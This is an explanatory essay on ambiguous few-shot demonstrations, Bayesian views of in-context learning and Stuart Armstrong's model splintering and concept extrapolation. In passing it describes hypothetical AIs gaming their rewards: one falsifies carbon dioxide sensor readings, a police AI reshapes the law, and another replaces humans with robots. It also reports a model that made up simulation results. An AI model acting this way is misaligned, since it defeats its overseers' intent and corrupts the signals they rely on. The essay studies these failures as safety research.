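# Model splintering and concept extrapolation: when few-shot examples fit several rules

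## Rules, examples and queries: the background

Large language models can perform a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, but those examples often fit more than one rule, and the rules may give different answers on the next input. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general form of this problem model splintering. Features that always occurred together stop occurring together in a new situation, and an old concept or goal then has several conflicting extensions. He calls the attempt to carry the concept safely into the new situation concept extrapolation. Armstrong was concerned at least as much with the goals of AI systems as with labelling text, but a labelling prompt is small enough to work through completely.

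One such prompt contains sixteen short labelled reviews. Eight praise a film and are labelled 1, and eight complain about a restaurant and are labelled 0. A final, unlabelled review praises a restaurant. The right answer is 1 if the labels record sentiment and 0 if they record topic. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts of this design to versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and found that the models strongly favoured sentiment.

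In-context learning means that a language model picks up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from fine-tuning, which changes the weights, whereas in-context learning happens when the model is already in use. Each review with its label is a demonstration, and the final unlabelled review is the query. A rule is consistent if it gives the right answer on every demonstration. Task ambiguity means that more than one task fits the prompt's instruction and demonstrations. This prompt is ambiguous because it has no instruction, and sentiment and topic are both consistent with the demonstrations.

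### Two kinds of query

Reviews of films and restaurants come in four combinations, and the two rules label them as follows.

| Review | Sentiment rule | Topic rule | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 | non-discriminating |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 | non-discriminating |
| Positive, restaurant | 1 | 0 | discriminating |
| Negative, film | 0 | 1 | discriminating |

The consistent rules give different answers on a discriminating query. Such a query exposes the conflict between the rules but doesn't help the model resolve it. For example, an unlabeled positive restaurant review is equally compatible with a user who sorts reviews by sentiment and one who sorts them by topic. Only the label would show which rule the user intends, and the label is what the user is asking for.

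A non-discriminating query causes a different problem, for whoever is testing the model. Both rules label a positive film review 1, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model followed. On a test set made entirely of positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, a model that follows sentiment and a model that follows topic would both score perfectly. Si and colleagues therefore tested only on reviews where the two rules conflict.

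### The arithmetic of ambiguous demonstrations

The standard formal treatment takes the rule to be an unknown quantity and the demonstrations to be evidence about it. Write D for the demonstrations, x for the query, y for its label and h for a rule. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

The probability of a label is an average over the rules, in which each rule counts in proportion to its posterior probability p(h | D), its probability in the light of the demonstrations. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the same sum over hidden tasks for the next token of any text. The posterior comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest as a statement about odds:

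p(h₁ | D) / p(h₂ | D) = [p(h₁) / p(h₂)] × Πᵢ [p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h₁) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h₂)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before any demonstration. Each remaining factor is for one demonstration, and is the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules give its label. If both rules fit a demonstration equally well, its factor is 1. If this is true of every demonstration, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many demonstrations the prompt has.

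Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.8 for sentiment and 0.2 for topic, and that 5% of labels are wrong whichever rule is true. Each of the sixteen demonstrations then has a probability of 0.95 under either rule, and all sixteen together have a probability of about 0.44. Because this number is the same for both rules, it cancels, and the probability of sentiment stays at 0.8. For the positive restaurant review, the formula gives the label 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

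The user now adds one labelled discriminating example, a positive restaurant review with the label 0. That label has a probability of 0.95 under the topic rule and 0.05 under the sentiment rule. The odds of sentiment to topic fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 19, and the probability of sentiment drops to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), about 0.17. A second example of the same kind lowers it to about 0.01. Another positive film review would not have changed the odds, whether labelled 1 or mislabelled 0, because each label has the same probability under both rules.

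The effect of one discriminating example depends on the prior. If the prior for sentiment were 0.99, the same example would lower the probability of sentiment to about 0.84, and the model would still answer by sentiment.

This is in tension with the common expectation that more examples make a task clearer. Jiang (2023) formalises that expectation in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. He assigns each message an ambiguity ε, an upper limit on the probability of any intention other than the author's actual one, and argues that the ambiguities of independent messages multiply. The gap between the model's predictions and the ideal ones then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. On the film and restaurant prompt, multiplication would reduce an ambiguity of 0.2 to 0.04 after two examples, whereas Bayes' rule leaves it at 0.2. Multiplication suits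 examples that are open to different misreadings, because each example then rules out misreadings that the others allow, but sixteen positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews all allow the same misreading.

### Grue

A discriminating example rules out topic, or nearly does, but other rules besides sentiment still fit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations make different predictions about the first emerald examined after t. Goodman replied to the objection that grue is an artificial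 predicate with a date hidden in it by pointing out that someone brought up on "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that we project "green" because people have long made successful predictions with it, which is a fact about speakers that examining more emeralds would not reveal.

The construction applies equally to prompts. Any consistent rule has a rival that agrees with it on every demonstration and gives the opposite label on the query. If the demonstrations leave m reviews uncovered, 2ᵐ ways of labelling those reviews are compatible with the prompt, which is 1,024 for ten reviews. A learner that gave all of them equal prior weight would put the next label at 50–50 whether it had seen sixteen demonstrations or sixteen thousand. Any learner that does better has a preference among consistent rules, and that preference did not come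 from the demonstrations. Si and colleagues reach the practical version of this conclusion for short prompts, that in-context learning succeeds only if the model's inductive bias (its leaning towards some rules over others) suits the task, or if something else in the prompt imposes a suitable bias.

### How far in-context learning is Bayesian

The formula gives the conclusions that the demonstrations justify. Whether language models compute anything like it is an empirical question, which researchers have debated since *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that they do. The paper reasons that a pretraining document usually keeps to one subject and one format, so a model that learns to predict the next word must infer from the text so far what sort of document it is reading. On this account, a model given a prompt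 of demonstrations infers what they have in common in the same way.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised case. Hidden Markov models generate the pretraining text by moving between unseen states and emitting a token at every step, and a "concept" sets the probabilities of the moves. They assume that the language model has learned the resulting distribution perfectly. If the concept behind the prompt is distinguishable from its rivals, the error of in-context learning falls to the lowest attainable level as demonstrations accumulate. A concept is distinguishable if the evidence inside each example, summed over its tokens, outweighs the disturbance from the unnatural joins between examples. This evidence includes the wording of the reviews as well as the labels. The odds calculation above left out the wording by assuming that the choice of reviews does not depend on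 the rule. But when two rules agree on the label of every demonstration, the labels contribute nothing to the sum.

For concepts that fail the condition, the paper shows that the excess error still shrinks as the examples get longer, roughly because concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar outputs. However, the proof assumes that the test input is drawn in the same way as the examples. A positive restaurant review after sixteen reviews like those above is a different sort of input, and the two rules' outputs for it differ as much as they can. The result is therefore reassuring only for non-discriminating queries.

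Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, and in-context learning failed when pretraining contained only one concept or when the prompt came from a concept outside the pretraining set. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which fits the Bayesian picture less well. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the theorem concerns an ideal predictor under stated assumptions and does not establish that arbitrary prompts in natural language trigger Bayesian inference.

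Critics of the Bayesian hypothesis focused mainly on order. If the order of observations carries no information, the observations are called exchangeable, and an exact Bayesian predictor must give the same prediction whatever their order. A related requirement is the martingale property. If a model generates further observations, adds them to its prompt and predicts again, its prediction must stay the same when averaged over many such runs, because the generated observations add no information about the world. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 simulated coin flips in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips but violated the property more often when they generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, nearly all the models failed. Falck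 and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis.

The models in that study are now old, but later work has mostly accepted the negative finding and disputed its importance. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure the resulting loss in bits, on a scale where guessing a fair coin flip loses one. After 256 observations, predictions derived from the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 model were 0.020 bits worse than the exact Bayesian ones for two-way outcomes and 0.039 bits worse for four-way outcomes. They were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to a simple running frequency. These gaps are small, but few-shot prompts contain far fewer than 256 observations. On a task of continuing pairs of numbers, the gap was 0.388 bits with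 25 pairs and 0.131 with 100. The tests themselves are also open to some doubt. *Position* (2026), a position paper on systems of AI agents, points out that checks of exchangeability and the martingale property can be sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to a mismatch between the model and the assumed statistics. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to repair the violations by stabilising a model's predictions so that they become coherent.

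Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires on flips of a biased coin, and that the deviations come mainly from badly calibrated priors. This result is favourable, but it offers little reassurance about ambiguous prompts. Enough flips will outweigh a bad prior, but sixteen demonstrations that fit two rules equally well give no evidence for one over the other, so the answer depends entirely on the prior.

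Experiments suggest that the ability depends heavily on whether a model can reason at length or run code before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein, gave each model the prior, the relevant probability distributions and the results of up to six experiments, and asked for the posterior. Five open models that had to answer immediately strayed far from the correct values, and their final success fell at least 30% short of an exact Bayesian agent's. When three of the models could reason at length first, the error nearly vanished in the worlds with an exact formula. In harder worlds, where the calculation needs simulation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results, but it matched the exact agent once it could run code. These strong results weaken any blanket claim that language models cannot do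 Bayesian inference in context. But Filbry and colleagues wrote the prior into the prompt. A user who pastes in sixteen reviews has not stated a prior over sentiment and topic, so the model must supply one, and it can still give an answer the user did not want even if it calculates perfectly.

Training can also change what a model does with incomplete evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and sees the user's actual choice after each. The model isn't shown how the user weighs price, duration, stops and departure time, and several sets of weights may fit the choices so far. The pretrained Gemma-2 9B model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant at close to the chance rate of one third. A copy trained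 on the user's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and a copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time, although those recommendations were sometimes wrong about the user. When the Bayesian-trained copy missed the assistant's first choice, it put on average 52% of its probability on the assistant's second choice and 17% on the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the copy trained on true choices. The assistant's recommendations reflect what the evidence supported at each point, which is harder to learn from labels that record only what the user wanted.

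## Bleggs and rubes: Armstrong's account of model splintering

Bayes' rule distributes probability over rules that someone has already listed. Armstrong's 2020 account of model splintering covers cases where the list itself changes, because the world contains a distinction that the old description lacked. His toy example comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow and contain palladium. While every object is one or the other, nobody needs a careful definition of "rube", because sorting by colour, shape or texture produces the same two piles. A definition becomes necessary when an object is both red and furred, because its colour matches a rube and its texture matches a blegg.

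Armstrong thinks that most everyday labels, like "rube", stand for bundles of correlated features. His later essay *Reward Splintering for AI Design* uses happiness as its example. Happiness currently goes along with smiling, saying "I am happy" in surveys, certain brain chemicals and a continuous identity. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a program that prints "I am happy" forever has only one of the usual signs. Whether to extend the word to such cases is partly a matter of choice. The choice matters little if the word is only used to describe, but it matters a great deal if an AI has the goal of increasing happiness. If the AI's designers decide that people with amnesia lack "true" happiness, the AI is free to sacrifice those people's happiness for other goals.

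### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" broad enough to cover the gas laws, Newtonian mechanics and a robot that sorts bleggs from rubes. What these have in common is that knowing some facts puts limits on others. He therefore writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}:

- F is the set of features, such as colour, pressure or momentum.
- E is the set of environments in which the model is more or less valid. Each environment is a possible combination of feature values.
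- Q is a probability distribution, which gives the probability Q(E₁ | E₂) of one set of environments given another.

For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E is the range of ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q is the ideal gas law.

A second model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covered and its predictions are at least as good, by some standard of accuracy or simplicity. A map q connects the two. It starts from a part of E\*, written E\*₀, and it must reach every environment in E. Usually q simply forgets the new features. Environments outside E\*₀ are situations for which the old model had no place. To compare the predictions, Armstrong translates the new ones back into the old terms:

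Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q maps into E₁. If Q\*₀ is at least as good as Q, then M\* refines M.

The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law in this sense. In Armstrong's version, it adds one feature, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up, and q drops that feature. The old model had a single environment for a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure, while the new one has several, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, which behave slightly differently. Pressure means the same thing in both models, so a goal stated in terms of pressure still makes sense in the new one.

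### One red furred cube

A reward function R gives each environment a score, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. A refactoring of R is a reward R\* in the new model that satisfies

R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

R\* must give a new environment the same score that its translation has in the old model.

Armstrong's starting model M has two features, red and smooth, and predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The reward counts red objects. A refined model M1 adds two more features, cube and dark (meaning that the object does not glow). Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the original reward. But so is counting smooth objects, counting cubes or counting dark objects, because among ordinary bleggs and rubes the four counts are equal. The same is true of any weighted sum

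αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

This condition allows negative weights. Armstrong considers an AI whose training has left it with the reward R_cube + 0.5R_smooth + 0.5R_dark − R_red. This reward gives every rube 1 and every blegg 0, as a human supervisor would, even though redness lowers an object's score. The effect of the negative weight shows up with unusual objects. The first mixed object in the table below is Armstrong's test case, and the second appears in Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” Models*, where it contains vanadium.

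| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, furred, dark egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

None of this matters yet in M1. The model can represent blue cubes and other mixtures, but Q gives them a probability of zero, so the refactorings give the same result for everything that can happen. The strange weighted sum works even when information is missing. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and the sum comes to 1 as it should.

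The next model, M2, divides colour more finely, into red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue. If all rubes fall under the first two shades and all bleggs under the last two, the old "red" corresponds to red plus reddish-purple, and every refactoring of the reward still agrees. Extra features alone therefore do not splinter a reward. M3 shows the basic case of splintering. It keeps the features of M2 but adds one object, a red, furred, dark cube, to a world that typically holds a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones now give different totals, and the original reward does not determine which is right.

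*Reward Splintering for AI Design* gives a less artificial version of the same sequence. After each conversation with an AI, a person clicks to say whether they were happy with it, and a happy click earns a reward of 1. The AI later acquires a feature for whether the person smiled, goes back through its old data and finds that smiles predict the reward almost perfectly. The reward could now have been about either the clicks or the smiles. Pursuing one also achieves the other, so the reward is intact, although the essay describes the rewarded feature as already splintered. (The 2020 account uses the word more strictly, and a feature splinters only when a reward for having that feature would splinter.) The reward itself splinters once the AI meets smiling people who leave before clicking and bored people who click at random.

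Splintering can also come from features that never competed in training. In another example from the essay, an AI is both a social worker, rewarded for making people happy, and a police officer, rewarded for enforcing the law. No training case involves both roles. When the AI first encounters someone whom enforcing the law would make unhappy, its rewards do not cover the situation. More knowledge can help, since the AI might work out that its programmers approve of both outcomes and then use their approval as a single, more general reward.

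### What counts as natural

The definition so far is too sensitive. Suppose the extra object in M3 is an ordinary rube, with palladium inside. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except this one. Both agree with the original reward on everything in the old model but disagree about the new object, so the reward has splintered under this definition. The same problem arises if the world merely continues for a few more seconds, and Armstrong compares it to grue.

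Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings. A refactoring is natural if it approximately matches the old reward wherever that reward applied, it has a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward, and the new features are themselves simple. Counting red objects and counting smooth objects are both natural refactorings, but counting all red objects except one presumably is not. A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has no natural refactoring in the new model, or has several that disagree.

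This works only if "simple" has a definite meaning. Armstrong didn't settle on one, but he suggested it might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. He also didn't specify how large a mismatch counts as a disagreement. In a world of a billion rubes, one furred cube changes the total by a billionth, which is within any reasonable tolerance. But if the AI's next task is to sort that cube, the two rewards differ completely. Armstrong suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with degrees of naturalness and splintering.

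Armstrong's later essay makes the role of simplicity explicit. It scores a candidate reward r by

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d measures how far r departs from the given rewards on the labelled data and c is the complexity of r. Suppose that "count red" and "count cubes" both fit the data perfectly and each have complexity 1, while "count red, except this object" has complexity 6. The first two score about 0.37 each and the third about 0.0025. The complexity term suppresses the artificial rival and leaves the real ambiguity between colour and shape alone, which is the right result.

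The essay then measures the conflict between the surviving candidates with the quantity

Σᵣ f(r)m(r) − m(Σᵣ f(r)r),

in which m(r) is the highest expected score that the AI could reach if it pursued r alone. Say that the AI can make one object, either a red egg or a blue cube. Pursuing each reward separately would earn 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74 in weighted terms, but no single action earns more than 0.37 from the mixture, so the conflict is 0.37. If the AI can also make an ordinary rube, one action satisfies both rewards and the conflict is zero. Above some threshold, the AI should conclude that its reward has splintered.

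The formula requires a measure of complexity, which depends on the vocabulary of the description, as Goodman's point about "grue" and "bleen" implies. Armstrong acknowledged a version of this when he noted that much depends on whether the AI's new feature records temperature itself or only how far it departs from the standard temperature. One reader also gave him an example where the artificial exception is the intended one. A factory manager keeps one rube in a display case for visitors, and a sorting machine should leave it there. With a preference for simple rewards, the machine would put that rube in the bin with the others unless it also had a feature for being on display.

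### Look back to the training environment

Armstrong also warns about the order in which an AI learns things. In one example, red objects are always cubes and blue objects are always eggs in the training environment, while colour and shape vary independently in the general environment. An AI may have a feature for colour only, or features for both colour and shape. The two environments and two sets of features make four possible models.

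| Features | Training environment | General environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | T₁ | G₁ |
| Colour and shape | T₂ | G₂ |

The AI begins in T₁ with the reward "count red objects". It then moves to G₁, the general environment, without learning about shape. Colour is its only feature, so the only natural refactoring of the reward is still "count red objects". Next it learns about shape and moves to G₂. "Count cubes" is not a candidate at this step, because G₁ already covers a world with red eggs and blue cubes, where counting cubes would give different totals from counting red objects. The reward again stays the same, and the AI never detects any splintering.

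Comparing G₂ directly with T₁ shows that the reward has splintered after all, because "count red" and "count cubes" always give the same score in the training environment but not in the general environment. Armstrong says that refactoring is transitive, meaning that a refactoring of a refactoring is also a refactoring of the original, while natural refactoring need not be. More exactly, each step has a single natural refactoring, but the overall change between T₁ and G₂ has two that conflict.

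Going through G₁ led the AI to favour colour without any evidence for it. An AI that began with a feature for shape alone would have favoured cubes on the same data. Armstrong concludes that an AI whose reward comes from a training environment should look for splintering directly from a model of that environment, rather than from its most recent refactoring.

This comparison can uncover problems that nobody was watching for. Suppose that neither the AI nor its supervisor knew during training what the objects were made of. The AI later learns about vanadium and palladium, and finds that every rube in training contained palladium but many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. Compared with the training environment, the reward has splintered along a feature that was in nobody's model during training. To check the old cases for the new feature, the AI must have kept its training data or a good enough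 model of it.

Features that never varied in training are harder to handle. An AI that learned to tell happy humans from sad ones has seen no robots in either group, so its reward doesn't penalise replacing the humans with cheerful-looking robots. Armstrong first suggested adding a term such as log Q(e), which is high for environments typical of the training data and falls steeply for unusual ones, but he immediately called the result too restrictive. If the date is a feature, every day after training is atypical, and an AI trained on people who happen to share some trait would penalise the existence of anyone without it. He proposed adding more varied positive and negative examples, or listing by hand the features that are allowed to change, which requires someone to know what those features are.

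### Why study the move between two imperfect models

The worry that a goal may not survive a change of worldview is older than Armstrong's term. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) described an agent whose goal refers to the things in its ontology, its inventory of what exists. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to decide what the goal now means before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Armstrong's formalism includes it as the extreme case. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he put such crises at one end of a continuum and the question of whether a repainted car is still a car at the other.

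Other approaches to AI safety often define a perfect reasoner and then try to approximate it. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. If new observations favored quantum mechanics over classical physics, AIXI would shift probability from one set of programs to another, as it does after every observation. It would still predict well, but nothing in the algorithm would signal that a goal stated in classical terms now needed attention. Armstrong wanted that moment to be visible, because it is the best time for an AI to act cautiously or ask a human.

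Armstrong concedes that a Bayesian can always describe such a transition afterwards, given a rich enough set of possible worlds. But he considers this misleading, because the difficulty lay in the missing feature and what to do about it, and the Bayesian description assumes that someone has already supplied that feature. The calculation with film and restaurant reviews likewise took two rules, sentiment and topic, as given and worked out their probabilities.

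Armstrong's other main argument is about values. Nobody can currently give an AI a complete moral system, whether or not they believe in objective moral truths, so there is no ideal to approximate. People have only a set of partial rules and some experience of extending them. He gives the example of honour, which has already splintered into reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and several other things. Someone in Homer's Greece would have felt that honour was one definite thing, but an AI that Homer had told to increase it would have no single quantity to increase today. Armstrong thinks that gender is splintering now and that happiness probably will. His slides mention a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist of the 1980s as someone with strong but underdefined preferences. When Yugoslavia broke up, loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia came into conflict.

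Concentrating on transitions is also practical, because a robot that sorts bleggs from rubes needs only a way to handle the ambiguous objects it actually meets, not a full theory of what a rube is. Knowing why an object is ambiguous also helps. More feedback will resolve the ambiguity if the human has a definite preference that the training data failed to express, but not if the human's own concept has splintered. In that case, the AI needs some other way to proceed.

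Almost everything Armstrong had recently read in AI safety seemed to him to be a case of model splintering, which he warned was not necessarily a good sign. Two years later he told AXRP that the formalism "may be too general", and that universality is easy to obtain in mathematics. He said it is easy to construct toy worlds in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails, so the formalism cannot show which kind of world human values belong to. He regarded that as mainly an experimental question, and this seems the right way to read the formalism. Once someone has chosen a measure of simplicity, it gives a precise way to say that a reward has splintered, but it leaves the choice between the resulting versions of the reward to other methods.

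### Concept extrapolation

The definitions in current use come from *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong wrote with three co-authors. It defines concept extrapolation as the ability to take a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one. Value splintering occurs when model splintering makes a reward, goal or preference invalid, and value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a concept of that kind.

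Their main example is the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A police AI trained on that definition would today arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. Once surgery made it possible for a patient's heart to stop without the other two following, people redefined death as brain death. If medicine learns to repair brains, they will have to change the definition again. Because people value preventing death, this is also a case of value extrapolation. A second example concerns an AI rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings from a network of sensors. If the AI learns to falsify the readings, its reward no longer depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere.

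In the 2020 account, splintering happens when someone moves to a new model, whereas in the primer Franklin and colleagues describe it mostly as a change in the environment that makes old definitions invalid. They also treat it as a variation on the familiar problem of distribution shift, a link that critics have questioned. Their definition of concept extrapolation gives a goal, to extend a concept safely while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, but no procedure for reaching it. When a concept splinters, people can disagree about which part of its meaning was the important one. Redefining death in terms of the brain looks obvious in hindsight because unresponsiveness and decay had always mattered more to people than the heartbeat did.

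Some concepts have only one plausible successor. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that the concepts of energy before and after relativity are different but clearly continuous, and that concepts in physics tend to have such clear successors. Temperature, however, has at least two: the physicist's definition, in terms of energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Which one correctly extends the old concept depends on what someone wants to use it for.

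### The prompt as a training environment

The film and restaurant prompt fits this scheme fairly well. The sixteen labelled reviews are the training environment. Sentiment and topic coincide in them, as colour and texture do in ordinary bleggs and rubes, and each consistent rule corresponds to a refactoring. A positive film review corresponds to an ordinary rube, and a positive restaurant review to the red furred cube. A preference for simple rules excludes "label by sentiment, except on this query" but leaves both sentiment and topic, which give the restaurant review different labels.

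Armstrong's warning about intermediate models also applies here. A person or program that summarised the sixteen reviews as "these labels record sentiment", discarded the reviews and applied that summary to the query would never discover the ambiguity. In-context learning has an advantage because the demonstrations are still in the prompt when the query arrives, though a language model may not use them to check for rival rules.

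The central part of Armstrong's formalism, the refinement of one model into another, fits few-shot prompting least well. A language model can distinguish praise from complaint and films from restaurants before it processes the prompt, and the prompt changes neither its weights nor its stock of features. The nearest equivalent is the move from T₂ to G₂, which keeps the same features and only widens the range of situations. Armstrong's technical definition of refinement allows this. *Reward Splintering for AI Design* fits more easily because it starts from labelled data and says splintering occurs when several reward functions agree on that data but differ widely elsewhere. Substituting "rule" for "reward function" and "demonstrations" for "data" gives a description of task ambiguity, together with the possibility of a discriminating query.

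Unlabelled data can also show which features matter. Armstrong described on AXRP an image task in which each picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros, labelled zero, or two ones, labelled one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds, since every curve of every digit predicts the label. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the useful division is between top and bottom, whereas pictures that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would show a different division. In a prompt, the query is often the only unlabelled example. It can show that sentiment and topic don't always go together, but a single review cannot show much about length, vocabulary or the other features that may also have matched the labels. For those, a language model has to rely on what it learned in training about how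 reviews vary.

Unlike Homer, the user who writes a prompt usually knows how their concept applies to a new case. Someone who labelled sixteen reviews by sentiment may never have thought about topic, but would know at once what label the positive restaurant review should get. Their concept is intact, but the examples don't fully express it. Prompts about honour or happiness could be ambiguous in a deeper way, with even the user not knowing the answer.

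Finally, a rule for labelling text is less dangerous than a reward, because a labeller answers the queries people give it, while an agent pursuing a reward can create new situations that break the correlations its training relied on. The police AI in *Reward Splintering for AI Design* learned its job while the law was fixed. If it becomes powerful enough to influence the law, it can raise its rate of enforcement by changing what the law requires. The essay recommends that the AI treat this case with extra caution.

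## Black cats and white dogs: how ambiguity differs from distribution shift

Armstrong introduced model splintering partly to think about out-of-distribution behaviour, which is how a system behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from. In the comments under his 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman objected that the link is weak. His example was a classifier for small colour pictures of cats and dogs. Every training picture is labelled correctly, but all the cats are black and all the dogs are white, so the classifier learns to tell them apart by colour. People then give it white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas. The classifier is now out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. Holtman suggested treating a move out of distribution as something that happens to a system, and splintering as something a learning system does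 to itself when it revises its features. He added that in most machine learning systems the features never change, because all the learning takes place in the parameters.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman replied that the two problems are prevented differently. An engineer can keep a system from ending up out of distribution by improving its environment or making the system detect when that environment drifts, but has to change the learning system itself to stop it from splintering its own concepts. Holtman favoured defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, because these stay the same however the model is later refined. The reward would then remain well defined, though an AI could still satisfy it by falsifying its carbon dioxide sensors. Holtman agreed that the options are much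 the same once the bad situation has arrived, such as switching the system off. Armstrong was more interested in what the system could do for itself while it was still running.

Armstrong's formalism covers the white cat as a move to a wider range of environments with the same features. But someone has to compare the two models, and Holtman's classifier doesn't compare them. Neither Armstrong nor Holtman separated out a defect in the classifier's evidence, which is that the training pictures already fit both "label by animal" and "label by colour" before anyone showed the classifier a white cat.

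### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as a picture, and y for its label. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments, or p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y). A joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

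The usual names for the types of shift depend on which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | The classifier learned from photographs and now receives drawings. |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Half the animals in training were cats, but only one in ten at a new shelter is. |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | usually p(x) | A user who used to label foxes as dogs now labels them as cats. |

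The training distribution contains no white cats, so p_train(y | x) is undefined for them. Most people would call their arrival a covariate shift, because a white cat is still a cat. A user who sorts by animal and a user who sorts by colour would both call it that, since each would say that the labelling rule has stayed the same, but the first would say the rule gives "cat" and the second would say it gives "dog". The name therefore doesn't help the classifier decide between the two labels.

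Concept shift is easier to confuse with ambiguity because it also involves two rules. But the user with the foxes switched from one rule to another, while the user with the white cat may have had a single rule in mind throughout.

### Two distributions, or evidence and rules

Distribution shift is a relation between two distributions. Ambiguity is a relation between the evidence and the set of rules that fit it. If H is the set of rules under consideration and D is the set of demonstrations, the consistent rules are

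C(D) = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every (xᵢ, yᵢ) in D}.

The demonstrations are ambiguous if C(D) contains more than one rule. This definition doesn't involve a probability distribution, so distribution shift and disagreement between rules can occur separately or together. In the table, the two consistent rules are animal and colour.

| Where the query comes from | Rules agree on it | Rules disagree on it |
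|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the demonstrations | A black cat | A white cat, from a collection where some animals break the colour pattern |
| Shifted distribution | A drawing of a black cat | A white cat, when the demonstrations came from a collection with only black cats and white dogs |

Disagreement without any shift is the least familiar case. Suppose a user picks pictures at random from one collection, in which 30% of the animals are white cats or black dogs and the rest are black cats or white dogs. Four demonstrations all follow the majority colour pattern with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which leaves the prompt ambiguous between animal and colour. The next animal, drawn the same way from the same collection, breaks the pattern with probability 30%, which makes the query discriminating. Both things happen together about 7% of the time, although the distribution never changes.

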